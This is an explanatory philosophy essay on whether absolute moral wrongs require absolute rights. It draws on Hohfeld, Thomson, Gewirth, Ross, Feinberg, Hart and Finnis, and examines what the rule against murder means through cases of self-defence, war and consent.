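# Absolute Moral Rules and Absolute Rights: Whether One Requires the Other, and What Follows If No Right Is Absolute

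## Rights, duties, and what "absolute" means

An absolute moral rule forbids a kind of act whatever the circumstances. An absolute right is one that nobody can ever justifiably infringe. Many people accept absolute rules but reject absolute rights, though the two ideas sound almost identical. Someone might believe, for example, that murder is always wrong but that every right has limits. She might say that an owner's right to his property gives way when a life is at stake, and that even the right to life does not protect a gunman from the police officer who shoots him to save a hostage. But if the right to life has limits, then killing a person is sometimes permissible, and it may seem that she must also give up her belief that murder is always wrong.

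Many people share her view of rights. The American moral philosopher Alan Gewirth argued against it in *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981), but he began by acknowledging that the denial of absolute rights is widely held and listing the cases that make it attractive. The right to life looks like the best candidate for an absolute right, but most people think that one may kill an attacker if nothing else will stop him from killing an innocent person, or kill a soldier who fights for an unjust aggressor. In other cases the person who dies has done nothing wrong. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the explorers behind him will drown unless they remove him; a child is strapped to the front of an aggressor's tank; the driver of a runaway trolley can avoid killing five people on one track only by killing one person on another. Before arguing against the common view, Gewirth set out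 what an absolute right would be.

### Claim-rights and their matching duties

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished four kinds of right. The kind at issue here is the claim-right, or claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. Philosophers call this pairing of claims with duties correlativity. If an employee has a claim to her wages, her employer has a duty to her to pay them, and if a landowner has a claim that his neighbour stay off the land, the neighbour has a duty to him to stay off. Some claims, such as a child's claim against abuse, hold against everybody. Hohfeld's other three kinds of right are liberties (having no duty to refrain from something), powers (being able to change what people owe one another) and immunities (being safe from such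 changes). The puzzle about murder does not depend on them.

The duty in Hohfeld's pairing is directed: B owes it to A in particular, and wrongs A by breaching it. The definition doesn't imply that every duty is directed. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, W. D. Ross (1930) considered using "claim" for moral demands in general but decided against it, partly because a claim seems to need two people. He believed that each of us has a duty to improve his own character, and he found it artificial to say that a man's character has a claim on him.

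The definition also doesn't specify how strong a right is. If you promise a friend to check on her houseplants, she has a claim against you of the same form as her claim that you not kill her. Both pair a right with a duty owed to her. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, following the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan, a claim entails a duty with a certain structure but doesn't determine the force of that duty. So you can know that someone has a right without knowing what, if anything, could justify going against it.

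### Infringing, violating and overriding

Gewirth used four terms for what can happen to a right, and he borrowed the distinction between two of them, infringing and violating, from the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Her best-known illustration comes from *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977). A child will die without a certain drug, and the only dose within reach is yours. It is in a locked box on your back porch, you are out of town, and nobody can contact you in time to ask. Thomson held that other people may break open the box and give the child the drug. Her example can illustrate all four of Gewirth's terms.

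| The right is | Meaning | With the locked box |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | The other person carries out the matching duty | A passer-by leaves the box alone |
| Infringed | The other person does not carry out the duty, whether or not this is justified | Somebody breaks the box open |
| Violated | The other person infringes the right unjustifiably | A thief breaks it open to sell the drug |
| Overridden | The other person infringes the right justifiably | Neighbours break it open to save the child |

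Thomson rejected the view that the neighbours act wrongly and we forgive them for it. An excuse needs grounds, such as rage that the victim provoked, ignorance of what one is doing, or panic that prevents thought. The neighbours may have none of these. They may break the box calmly, after weighing everything that matters, and a bystander who told them that they ought not to go ahead would be saying something false. When a right is overridden, therefore, the person who infringes it does nothing wrong and needs no excuse.

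Gewirth defines an absolute right as one that nothing can override in any circumstances. Thomson put the same idea in terms of stringency, her word for how much it takes to override a right. An absolute right is infinitely stringent, so every infringement of it is a violation. Your right to the drug is not absolute, because the child's need is enough to override it. Your right not to be killed is more stringent. If the neighbours could save the child only by killing you, they would have to let the child die. However many such cases we find, they don't show that the right is absolute, because a single justified infringement in another case would show that it isn't. If the right not to be tortured were absolute, it would be wrong to torture a terrorist even if that were the only way to find out where he had hidden a bomb.

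Whether a right is absolute depends partly on how it is described. The right of all innocent people not to be killed can be read as the right of all people not to be killed, with an exception added. If every such restriction counts as an exception, hardly any right is absolute, but if none does, any right can be made absolute by writing enough exceptions into it. Gewirth dealt with this by limiting what the description of a right may include. Ordinary practical thinking must be able to recognise the description, which rules out long lists of qualifications. A valid moral principle must justify each restriction, which allows a restriction to innocent people but not one based on race or religion. The description also may not mention disasters that could follow from respecting the right. Otherwise, "a right not to be killed unless sparing you would be disastrous" could count as absolute, because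 the main objection to absolute rights would already be written into it as an exception.

Gewirth also thought that the question should be about fairly specific rules. Someone can hold that a very general principle, such as the golden rule or the principle of utility, is universally valid and still have no view on whether the right to life or the right to free speech can ever be overridden. If such general principles counted, even a utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they produce, could count as an absolutist. The absolute rights would then be whichever ones maximise utility when respected, and these could change from one situation to the next.

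### Exceptionless, universal and objective

So far "absolute" has meant exceptionless. Other writers use the word differently, which causes much confusion. The University of Texas glossary entry *Moral Absolutism*, from Ethics Unwrapped, uses the term for belief in a universal set of moral values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* contrasts "absolute" with "relative to the moral standard of some person or group". In this report, "no right is absolute" means that every right has exceptions. A reader used to the other senses may mistake it for the claim that rights depend on local custom or are a matter of opinion.

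A rule is universal if it applies to everyone, at all times and places. Shelly Kagan uses "absolute" in this sense in *Answering Moral Skepticism*, where he contrasts absolute morality with the relativist view that what a person ought to do depends on the moral code of that person's society. A universal rule can contain exceptions. One of Kagan's examples is the principle that killing is wrong except in self-defence, which is naturally understood to apply, with its exception, to members of every society. People can also have different duties in practice under the same universal rule. For example, a principle about keeping promises applies to everyone, but only someone who has promised to help a neighbour move house has to turn up.

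"Objective" is harder to define, and Kagan distinguishes two ordinary uses. In the first, it means only that there are right and wrong answers. Facts about diet are objective in this sense even though they vary from person to person. Someone short of calcium should eat more dairy, someone who is lactose intolerant should avoid it, and either could be mistaken about which diet to follow. The second use is more demanding and requires that the facts not depend on anybody's attitudes. Facts about chemistry meet this standard, but facts about what is in fashion do not, even though there are right answers about what people were wearing in a given year.

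Ross took morality to be objective in the demanding sense and still allowed exceptions to its familiar rules. He compared the basic principles of duty to the axioms of geometry and arithmetic, and held that they belong to the nature of any possible universe that contains moral agents. He also thought it sometimes right to lie or break a promise. These views are consistent because his principles state only what counts for or against an act. He was certain that keeping a promise counts in an act's favour. But he thought that whether a particular promise ought to be kept depends on everything else morally significant about the situation, and that we can only form a considered opinion about this and take a moral risk. The exceptions therefore cast no doubt on the principle. A person who breaks a promise to help the victims of an accident can be objectively right to do so, even though the promise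 objectively counted against it.

A rule can also be exceptionless without being universal. Kagan imagines one society whose code permits some white lies and another whose code forbids every lie. If relativism were true, members of the stricter society would be under a rule with no exceptions, but the rule would not bind members of the other society. It would also be objective only in the weaker sense, because it would rest on what people in the stricter society happen to accept.

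Someone can deny that any right is absolute without taking a side on whether morality is objective or whether relativism is true. A person who says that every right has limits may think that those limits are the same for everybody and that people can be wrong about where they lie. None of this shows that morality is objective or that relativism is false.

### How strong a right can be

*Views on the Strength of Rights*, a teaching chart by the philosopher Richard Lee, marks three positions according to what can override a right. Nothing can override an absolute right. Only another right can override a right that works as a trump. Other moral considerations, such as the good an act would do, can override a prima facie right, now more often called a pro tanto right.

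The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps. A right with this strength takes priority over aims that are not rights, such as increasing national wealth, however large the gain. Rights still have to be ranked against one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a road junction, where a driver facing a flashing yellow light has priority over one facing a flashing red, and an ambulance with its sirens on has priority over both. An absolute right would have to take priority over everything that could conflict with it, including other rights, economic efficiency and the saving of lives.

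Not every right can override every other right, because rights conflict. Gewirth ranked conflicting rights by how necessary their objects are for human action, so that one person's right not to be lied to yields to another's right not to be killed. This ranking helps less when both people stand to lose their lives. Gewirth observed that the difficulty comes largely from the belief that people have equal rights. If a society gave one class superior rights, as many have done, conflicts between that class and the rest would be easy to settle, and the upper class's rights would be absolute at least against everyone below.

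"Pro tanto" is Latin for "to that extent". A pro tanto right or duty has real moral weight, but other considerations can outweigh it. The idea owes most to Ross, whose example is a promise to meet a friend for a trivial purpose. If you could prevent a serious accident by missing the appointment, you should miss it. You still had a reason to keep the promise, but you had a stronger reason to break it. Ross called such reasons "prima facie duties" and apologised for the phrase when he introduced it. A prima facie duty is not strictly a duty, and the Latin, which means "at first sight", suggests an appearance that may vanish on a closer look. Ross meant a fact about the situation that remains even when something else outweighs it. Kagan, quoted in the reference article *W. D. Ross*, called the label misleading and argued that Ross meant pro tanto reasons.

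A pro tanto right can be strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives the case of an innocent person whose death would save other people. Killing him to save two strangers would presumably be wrong, because his right to life outweighs the good of the extra life saved, but killing him to save a billion would presumably be permissible. If both judgments are correct, his right is pro tanto, even though it might not be outweighed in any situation that anyone is likely to face.

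The line between trumps and pro tanto rights is less sharp than Lee's chart makes it look. Suppose the authorities torture a terrorist to find a hidden bomb. One can say that the good of preventing a disaster outweighs his right not to be tortured, which makes the right pro tanto. But the people near the bomb have rights to life, and Gewirth pointed out that someone who defends the torture may be appealing to those rights. In that case, other rights have overridden the terrorist's right, which could still be a trump. Gewirth answered that talk of a disaster usually refers to the combined loss of a large group, whereas a right belongs to a distinct individual. So that the description of the threatened loss would not matter, he asked whether any individual has a right that no consideration may ever override, even a catastrophe for the rights of many others.

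Someone who says that every right has limits denies that any right is absolute. If she also says that murder is always wrong, she accepts an absolute prohibition, meaning one without exceptions. These views are consistent only if an absolute prohibition doesn't require an absolute right.

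## Does denying absolute rights mean denying absolute wrongs?

Someone who believes that murder is always wrong and that every right has limits faces an argument that her two beliefs contradict each other. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No right is absolute. For every right, there is some possible situation in which a person could justifiably infringe it.
2. Every absolute wrong breaches a duty owed to someone. If a kind of act is never permissible, anyone who does it breaks a duty to somebody not to do that kind of act.
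3. Directed duties come with matching rights. If B owes A a duty not to do something, A has a right that B not do it.
4. Therefore, no kind of act is an absolute wrong.

Suppose that murder is an absolute wrong. By premise 2, a murderer breaks a duty not to murder that he owes to somebody, presumably the victim. By premise 3, the victim has a right not to be murdered. Murder is never permissible, so nobody can justifiably infringe that right, which makes it absolute. But premise 1 rules out absolute rights. Murder therefore can't be an absolute wrong, and the same reasoning applies to any other kind of act.

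The argument is valid, so she has to reject a premise or give up her belief about murder. She has already accepted premise 1, and premise 3 is half of the correlativity that defines a claim-right. That leaves premise 2, here called the victim premise, which is easy to assume without noticing.

### From an absolute right to an absolute wrong

Without the victim premise, correlativity supports only the opposite inference, from absolute rights to absolute wrongs. Suppose A has an absolute right that B not torture him. B then has a correlative duty to A not to torture him. If B tortures A, B infringes the right, and nothing could justify this because the right is absolute. Torturing someone who holds such a right is therefore an absolute wrong.

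*Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022), a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, shows how one can also use the link between rights and duties to refute a claim to a right. If you claim a right to all the pencils in the world, anyone can prove you wrong by finding one person who has no duty to give you his pencil.

So if there are no absolute wrongs, there are no absolute rights. The argument about murder needs the converse, that if there are no absolute rights, there are no absolute wrongs, and this doesn't follow. Every mother is a parent, so a room without parents has no mothers in it, but a room without mothers may still have fathers in it. In the same way, there could be absolute wrongs that infringe no absolute right, and the argument needs the victim premise to rule them out.

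### Matching a duty to the right right

In *The Correlativity of Rights and Duties*, the American philosopher David Lyons (1970) examined how closely rights and duties correspond. He began with a case of perfect correspondence, in which Bernard owes Alvin ten dollars. Alvin has a right to be paid, Bernard has a duty to pay him, and neither could exist without the other. If Alvin forgives the debt, both end. The right and the duty also have the same content, expressed in the passive voice for the right ("to be paid by Bernard") and in the active voice for the duty ("to pay Alvin"). If Bernard also has a duty to apologise to Alvin, that duty doesn't match Alvin's right to be paid, because its content is different.

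Lyons denied that all rights fit this pattern. He imagined Alvin standing on a soapbox and lawfully addressing a crowd about the Vietnam War when some private citizens attack him and drive him off. They have broken the prohibition on assault, but this prohibition is not the duty that matches Alvin's right to speak, because it does not depend on his having that right. It would have protected him even if his speech had been illegal. Similarly, nobody may kill Alvin to stop him stealing sweets from a baby, or torture him to make him keep a promise, though he has no right to steal the sweets or break the promise.

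The legal scholar Glanville Williams (1956), in *The Concept of Legal Liberty*, suggested avoiding this kind of mistake by describing the right and the duty in the same words. A duty not to gag someone implies that he has a right not to be gagged, but not that he has a right to speak freely.

The people who attacked Alvin infringed his right not to be assaulted, so Lyons's example doesn't provide an absolute or ordinary wrong without a right. But Lyons's point about content, together with Williams's rule, changes what the argument about murder can prove. The duty not to murder matches a right not to be murdered, which is narrower than a right to life. If the trapped explorers may kill the man blocking the cave, the right to life has an exception. It doesn't follow that the right not to be murdered has one, because killing him might not be murder.

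This gives the woman in the example a partial defence. If she denied absolute rights because of cases like the cave, her evidence concerned broad rights, such as the right to life. She can keep her judgments about those cases and still think that murder is always wrong. But she may then have to admit that people have one absolute right, the right not to be murdered. How much she would be admitting depends on whether "murder" simply means wrongful killing.

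### Why murder is a hard case for her

The victim premise is very plausible for murder, because a murderer wrongs the person he kills, though he may also offend against the state. Some other offences seem to break a duty that is not owed to the people they affect. Williams observed that in English law the duty not to obstruct a highway is, strictly speaking, owed to the state. The only duty owed to an individual traveller is not to cause him special damage beyond the inconvenience to everyone else.

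In *The Nature and Value of Rights* (1970), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg imagines a world without such duties. The people of Nowheresville, as he calls it, are kind, charitable and law-abiding, but they have no rights. Drivers stop at red lights because the law requires it, but they don't owe this to one another. If two cars collide, neither driver has grounds for complaint against the other, whoever was at fault. We can extend Feinberg's example to murder. A murderer in Nowheresville would have broken the law, and his neighbours might be horrified, but he would not have wronged his victim, even though wronging the victim seems to be what is most obviously wrong with murder.

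So if she thinks that murder is always wrong, and that it always wrongs the victim by breaching a duty not to murder him, she can't also say, without qualification, that nobody has an absolute right. The argument works for this kind of act, at least on the definition of "absolute right" used so far. But it was supposed to rule out every absolute wrong, and it can do that only if the victim premise is true of all of them.

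### Wrongs that may infringe nobody's right

Feinberg distinguished two meanings of "duty". Originally, a duty was something due to someone else, such as repaying a loan or keeping an agreement. All duties in this sense come with rights. But people now use the word for anything they must do, whether because of another person's rights, the law, an authority or their own conscience. Many duties in this broader sense have no matching right. If you have a duty to give to charity and can choose among many deserving recipients, none of them can demand your money. Feinberg also repeated an example that the philosopher H. B. Acton took from a novel by André Malraux. A prisoner who is going to be burned alive gives all his poison to fellow prisoners facing the same death, so that they can kill themselves first. He may well have thought this was his duty, even though they had no more right to the poison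 than he did.

In *Do We Need Rights in Bioethics Discourse?*, Sim considers a less dramatic case from medicine, in which doctors have a duty to treat some poor patients without charge. If the doctors may choose which patients to treat and when, no particular patient has a right to free treatment. Sim concludes that there may be a duty even where we can find no right.

These examples show that a person can act wrongly without infringing a right. But none of the duties in them is absolute. For example, a doctor may cancel a free clinic to deal with an emergency. Someone defending the argument about murder could therefore accept all the examples and still insist that *absolute* wrongs always infringe someone's right. A counterexample would have to be an act that is wrong without exception and infringes nobody's right.

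One candidate is killing someone who has asked to die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that holders can waive some rights, such as the right that a promise be kept. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought this kind of control was part of what rights add to morality. Teaching notes from Pomona College explain his view that a person who is owed a duty can release the other person from it. Suppose a dying man, well informed and thinking clearly, asks a friend to kill him. If he can waive his right not to be killed, his friend no longer owes him a duty not to do it. Many people would conclude that the friend may kill him. Others think killing an innocent person is always wrong, even at his own request, perhaps because human life is sacred. If they also accept that the man has waived his right, they believe in an absolute wrong that infringes no right of the victim's.

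One could reply that nobody can waive the right to life, so the killing would infringe the man's right despite his request, and the victim premise would still hold. But this turns his right into a restriction on him. Sim finds it counterintuitive for rights to bind the people who hold them, and points out that a patient can waive the right to confidentiality. Some people will think that life is different, so the example won't persuade everyone. But it does show that the victim premise isn't true by definition, because a person can coherently believe that the duty not to kill remains after the corresponding right has been waived.

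A right that its holder can't give up is different from one that nobody may override. Even if the man in the cave can't give up his right to life, it may be permissible for the explorers to kill him. Conversely, the holder of an absolute right could be free to waive it, and if he did, other people could do what it had forbidden without infringing it.

Forfeiture, the loss of a right through one's own wrongdoing, works in a similar way. If a gunman forfeits his right not to be killed by threatening a hostage, the police officer who shoots him infringes no right, so the shooting doesn't show that the right to life can be overridden. This matters for premise 1 because some of the best-known examples against absolute rights, including the attacker and the soldier in an aggressor's army, may be cases of forfeiture. The man in the cave and the child tied to the tank, however, have done nothing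 to forfeit their rights, so if killing them is permissible, their rights have been overridden.

If people can forfeit their rights, some acts may also be wrong without wronging anyone. An opponent of the death penalty might accept that a murderer has forfeited his right to life and still think that the state must never execute him, because of what executions do to the society that carries them out. She would believe in an exceptionless prohibition that doesn't depend on the murderer's rights.

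Suppose that God forbids suicide absolutely and that people owe God obedience. Suicide would then breach a duty owed to God, and by correlativity God would have an absolute right. This is consistent with the victim premise but contradicts premise 1, unless that premise is only about human rights, which is probably what most people mean when they say that no right is absolute. On that reading, the argument fails, because the absolute wrong could correspond to a right of God's. A believer might instead hold that God forbids suicide without having any rights in Hohfeld's sense. On either view, she can say that suicide is always wrong while denying that any human being has an absolute right.

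Duties to oneself raise a different difficulty. If a man owes himself a duty not to commit suicide, then by correlativity he has a right against himself. But if he can waive that right, he can release himself from the duty whenever he wants, and it is hard to see how such a duty could bind him. One solution is to say that the right can't be waived. Another is that the duty concerns him but isn't owed to anybody, as Ross seems to have thought about the duty to improve one's own character. An absolute duty of this second kind would be a counterexample to the victim premise.

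Cruelty to animals is probably the most persuasive case. Sim argues that we can understand what it would mean for animals to have rights, even if we deny that they have any. Someone who denies that animals have rights may still be certain that torturing a dog for amusement is wrong in every possible situation. She would say that people have a duty not to do it, but don't owe that duty to the dog. Her opponent may answer that torturing the dog obviously wrongs the dog, so it must have a right. That may be true, but the certainty that the act is wrong can't establish it, because the question at issue is whether an absolute wrong must infringe somebody's right.

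### A morality made only of rights

The victim premise would be much easier to defend if violating rights were the only way to act wrongly. Hart (1979), in *Between Utility and Rights*, attributed this view to the American philosopher Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends minimal government. According to Hart, Nozick's morality consists almost entirely of a few stringent rights against being killed, assaulted or coerced, and against losing legitimately acquired property. As long as nobody violates these rights, the amount of misery or inequality a society produces makes no moral difference. On this view, a state that taxes its citizens to relieve poverty acts wrongly, however desperate the poor may be.

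Hart asked why anyone should assume that there is "only one form of moral wrong". The only answer he found in Nozick's book was that the alternative is a utilitarianism that sacrifices individuals whenever this increases total happiness, as though everyone were part of one large person. Hart agreed that this is a serious objection to utilitarianism, but he thought Nozick had offered a false choice. We can care about people's suffering, and require others to help relieve it, without treating anyone as a mere part of a larger whole. Taking some of a man's income to save others from great suffering is very different from taking one of his vital organs.

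Hart was concerned with poverty and inequality and didn't discuss whether absolute wrongs require absolute rights, but his description of Nozick shows where the argument about murder would succeed. Hart called Nozick's rights "near absolute" because Nozick may have allowed exceptions to avoid a catastrophe. If Nozick did, none of these rights is absolute. If violating them is also the only way to act wrongly, then no kind of killing, assault or theft is wrong in all circumstances. Someone who thinks morality contains more than rights can reject this reasoning.

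### Three levels of absolutism

A different kind of counterexample comes from Gewirth's distinction between three levels at which somebody might believe in absolutes. Gewirth defined them as follows:

| Level | What is absolute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principle absolutism | A very general moral principle | The golden rule, or the principle of utility |
| Rule absolutism | A fairly specific right, with its matching duty | The right of all innocent people to life |
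| Individual absolutism | One person's right to a particular thing at a particular time and place, once every ground for overriding it there has failed | An owner's right, one afternoon, that a particular thief not take her medicine |

The principle of utility requires everyone always to do whatever produces the most good. It has no exceptions, so doing less good than one could is an absolute wrong. But the principle gives no specific right absolute protection, because it requires breaking a promise, taking someone's property or killing an innocent person whenever doing so would produce the most good. A utilitarian can therefore accept one absolute prohibition while denying that any right at the level of rule absolutism is absolute.

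This counterexample is limited because it combines an absolute wrong at the level of general principles with a denial of absolute rights at the level of specific rules. At the level of principles, even a utilitarian can count as believing in absolute rights. The example refutes the claim that an exceptionless moral requirement must protect some specific right absolutely. But it doesn't provide an absolute wrong as specific as murder or torture, for which we need an example like the dog or the dying man.

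The levels also help clarify premise 1. Hardly anyone denies that there are absolute rights at the level of individual absolutism, because that would mean that no right ever prevails in an actual situation. The owner's right to her medicine prevails against the thief, even if it would yield to the needs of a dying child. People who say that no right is absolute usually mean rights such as life, property and free speech, which belong to the level of rule absolutism.

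### Never overridden, or decisive on its own

"Absolute right" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters even for wrongs with victims. It can mean a right that nobody can ever justifiably infringe, or a right whose own weight is greater than that of anything that could oppose it. A right of the second kind can never be justifiably infringed. But a right that could be outweighed on its own might also never be justifiably infringed, because other considerations might always add enough weight against infringing it.

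A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a person's right not to be tortured has a weight of 10, and the strongest reason anyone could have for torturing him has a weight of 12. If the right were the only consideration against torture, torture would sometimes be permissible. But suppose torture also always corrupts the torturer, which adds a weight of 5 against it. The total weight against torture is then 15, so torture is always wrong. Nobody can justifiably infringe the victim's right, even though the right alone wouldn't always outweigh the reasons for torturing him.

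Many philosophers discuss how much weight rights carry. Brink (2024), in *Two Conceptions of Rights*, describes a view on which rights are important contributions to a moral debate that often, but not always, settle it. Rumbold denies that we can tell how stringent a right is just from knowing that it is a right. Sim warns that even if we call a right the strongest moral claim a person can make, it may not be the strongest claim in the situation, just as the highest bid you can afford at an auction may not be the winning bid.

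Suppose the woman who denies absolute rights means that no right has enough weight of its own to defeat every possible opposing consideration. She can then consistently believe that murder is always wrong, and even that it always wrongs the victim. The argument from premises 1 to 4 fails on this reading, because the fact that nobody may ever infringe a right doesn't show that the right alone explains why. If she means instead that, for every right, there is some possible situation in which somebody could justifiably infringe it, she still has to accept an absolute right in the case of murder or give up one of her other beliefs.

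The defence based on weight requires a limit on how strong the reasons for an act could become, which was 12 in the example. But if the reasons for torturing one person include saving the lives of others, and each additional life adds the same weight, the total will exceed 15 once there are enough lives. To avoid this, she could say that certain benefits don't count as reasons for torture or murder, however large they are. She would then have to explain what excludes them. If she says the victim's right does, she has given that right the unbeatable force she wanted to deny it.

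### Who makes the inference?

The legal philosopher John Finnis argues from absolute wrongs to absolute rights in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), one of the best-known modern defences of natural law. *Does Finnis Get Natural Rights for Everyone?* (Discher 1999) reconstructs his argument. Finnis believes that some goods are basic, meaning that their value doesn't derive from anything else. He lists seven: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and "religion", by which he means thinking about ultimate questions. He also believes that it is always unreasonable to choose directly against a basic good. Some acts towards people involve such a choice, so a reasonable person will never do them.

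Finnis infers from exceptionless duties that there are absolute human claim-rights "correlative" to them. These include the right not to have one's life taken directly as a means to an end, the right not to be condemned on charges known to be false, and the right not to be deprived of the capacity to have children. If this inference is sound, anyone who denies that people have these absolute rights must also deny that the matching duties are exceptionless. Finnis is therefore committed to the disputed inference from denying absolute rights to denying absolute wrongs, for duties that people owe to one another.

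That does not commit him to it for every absolute wrong. His requirement forbids choosing directly against a basic good in oneself as well as in other people. A man who directly destroys a basic good in himself would break it, but it isn't clear whose right he would infringe, for the same reasons that duties to oneself are puzzling.

Discher doubts the argument's claim that life is a basic good in itself, since what matters may be a life that includes freedom and reason. If he is right, it is less certain that the duties are exceptionless. He also objects that a ban on attacking basic goods gives people only rights against certain kinds of treatment. The ban forbids me to kill a hungry stranger, for example, but it doesn't follow that I must share my food with him. Discher allows, however, that if the goods in question really are basic, a duty not to harm people in certain ways would give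 them a right against that harm.

Gewirth also reasons from a duty to a right. In a passage quoted in Pomona College's notes, he argues that a son's duty not to torture his mother to death holds whatever other people threaten to do, and concludes that her matching right remains absolute. Like Finnis's inference, his concerns an act with a victim.

Sim thinks rights and duties can both be outweighed, but he doesn't infer that there are no absolute duties from the claim that there are no absolute rights. He gives two reasons for denying that rights are absolute. First, having a right to do something doesn't guarantee that doing it is right. A patient may have a right to scarce medical resources and still ought not to insist on them when others are critically ill. Second, rights conflict. If a fetus has an absolute right to life and a woman has an absolute right to control her own body, there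 may be no way to respect both.

Conflict is less of a problem for absolute prohibitions than for absolute rights. Williams described a man who sells the same watch to two people and can't deliver it to both. If each buyer had an absolute right to the watch, the seller could not avoid doing something absolutely wrong. Prohibitions are usually easier to satisfy together, since a person can avoid murder, torture and perjury all at once. This may be why some people find absolute wrongs easier to believe in than absolute rights. But it gives them no reason to reject every absolute right, because a right not to be tortured requires other people only to refrain from torture, and they can respect that right for everyone at the same time.

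### What would follow if the argument worked

Suppose the victim premise is true and no right is absolute, so there are no absolute wrongs. It would not follow that nothing is really wrong, because a rule can be objective and still have exceptions.

Even if there were no absolute wrongs, it wouldn't follow that anything may be done. It would follow only that every kind of act is permissible in some possible situation, which may not be one that people actually face. Neighbours may break into your locked box to get a drug that would save a child's life, but a thief still may not break into it to sell the drug. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy (1989) made a similar point in *Individual Rights and Collective Goods* about rights that can yield to the interests of a community. Such rights can have priority without always prevailing, since anyone who wants to set them aside needs stronger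 grounds than those in their favour. If killing an innocent person against his will were justifiable only when a billion other people would otherwise die, it would not be an absolute wrong, but no one who has killed an innocent person would be any less guilty as a result.

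## What the rule against murder says and does

Almost everyone agrees that murder is always wrong, but people can mean two different things by this. If "murder" means wrongful killing, the claim is true by definition, just as an overpayment is always too much. It has no exceptions, because anyone who came to think a particular killing was justified would stop calling it murder. For the same reason, it can't help someone decide whether she may kill, since she would have to work out whether the killing was wrong before she could tell whether it was murder.

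"Murder" can also mean intentionally killing an innocent person. The belief that murder is always wrong is then a substantive claim that people can dispute. We can usually establish whether a killing was intentional and the victim innocent before we decide whether it was justified. The man stuck in the mouth of the cave is innocent, so someone who thinks the explorers may kill him to save themselves has to give up the rule on this reading. On the first reading, she can keep it by saying that killing him would not be murder.

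### A killing in self-defence and a killing in war

Suppose a man breaks into a flat and comes at the tenant with a knife. She has a gun and no way out, and she shoots him dead. If murder is wrongful killing, she is a murderer only if she was wrong to shoot. Most people would say she wasn't, and a strict pacifist would say she was, but both could still agree that murder is always wrong. If murder is the intentional killing of an innocent person, she did not murder the man, because he was trying to kill her. The pacifist can still condemn her, but only under a broader rule against killing anyone.

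Now suppose the attacker was psychotic and believed the tenant was about to kill him. He was not to blame for what he did, but he was just as dangerous. "Innocent" comes from a Latin word for "not harming", and it can still mean either harmless or blameless. The tenant has murdered an innocent man if it means blameless, but not if it means harmless.

War makes this ambiguity more important. Suppose a soldier defending her country shoots an enemy conscript unloading ammunition behind the lines, who would have gone to prison if he had refused to serve. On the first reading, whether the rule forbids this again depends on a separate judgment about whether the killing was wrong. If the rule protects everyone who is blameless, it probably protects this conscript, and it forbids much of ordinary fighting, even by the side whose cause is just. If it protects everyone who is harmless, it doesn't protect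 him, though whether it protects the army's cooks is debatable.

| The killing | Murder as wrongful killing | Murder as intentionally killing a blameless person | Murder as intentionally killing a harmless person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant shoots a would-be murderer | Only if she was wrong to shoot | No | No |
| The tenant shoots a psychotic attacker | Only if she was wrong to shoot | Yes | No |
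| The soldier shoots a conscript unloading ammunition | Only if she was wrong to shoot | Yes, if he had no real choice | No |

The word "intentionally" also limits the rule. On the usual understanding, a pilot who bombs an ammunition depot, knowing that the explosion will kill a family next door but not aiming at their deaths, does not murder them. A pilot who bombs the family's house to frighten the government into surrender does murder them. Anyone who thinks that only the number of deaths matters will find it hard to see why the rule should treat the pilots so differently.

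### The commandment and the criminal law

The best-known rule against killing is one of the Ten Commandments. The King James Bible translates it as "Thou shalt not kill", which seems to forbid all killing, while most recent English versions have "You shall not murder". The commandment can't have been meant as a ban on all killing, because the same books of the Bible that contain it also permit killing in battle. They also treat a householder who kills a thief breaking in at night as innocent, though he is guilty if he kills the thief after sunrise.

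"Murder" is closer to the Hebrew, but not an exact match. The Bible never uses the Hebrew word to describe killing in war, but the Book of Numbers uses it for a person who kills by accident and has to stay in a city of refuge. Whichever word translators choose, readers need the surrounding laws to find out which killings the commandment covers. The law about the thief helps because a householder can apply it by considering whether it is dark, without already having to know whether killing the thief would be justified.

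Modern criminal law defines murder in more than one way. In the English common law tradition it is unlawful killing with "malice aforethought", which roughly means an intention to kill or to do serious injury. "Unlawful" excludes killings the law permits, such as those in self-defence, so it is trivially true that murder is always against the law. German law uses the word "murder" for the worst intentional killings. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Reports of Judgments and Decisions* (2013), article 211 of the German Criminal Code classifies an intentional killing as murder if it has certain aggravating features, such as greed, treachery or the aim of covering up another crime. The penalty is life imprisonment. A man who kills his neighbour in a sudden rage may not be a murderer under this definition, but he has still killed an innocent person on purpose. We cannot learn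 from either definition which killings are morally wrong without exception.

### Gewirth's three tests

Someone who thinks no right is absolute might still admit that people have an absolute right not to be murdered. How much she concedes also depends on what "murder" means. If it means wrongful killing, she concedes almost nothing. A justified killing would not infringe a right not to be killed wrongfully, so nobody could justifiably infringe that right, even if thousands of killings were justified. She can still hold that every right has limits, in the sense she had in mind. But if "murder" means intentionally killing an innocent person, she has abandoned her view.

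Gewirth's tests for building a restriction into an absolute right help explain the difference. Ordinary thinking must be able to recognise the restriction, a valid moral principle must justify it, and it must not mention the disasters that might follow from respecting the right.

"Innocent" easily passes the first test because people use the idea all the time, even if they sometimes mean blameless and sometimes harmless. Gewirth covered both meanings by restating innocent people's right to life as a general right with exceptions. In his version, everyone has a right not to be killed, except people who are not innocent and people who must be killed to stop them from killing someone else. The psychotic attacker falls under the second exception, whether or not he is to blame.

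Gewirth thought "innocent" also passed the second test. That seems right for the man with the knife, but it depends on what a person has to be innocent of. A man who has cheated on his taxes is not entirely innocent, but nobody thinks he has lost his protection against being killed. If "innocent" means innocent of anything that would justify killing him, we have to know which killings are justified before we can apply the rule, and the second reading becomes the same as the first. To avoid this, the rule has to specify the kind of guilt or threat that matters, such as taking part in an attack on somebody's life.

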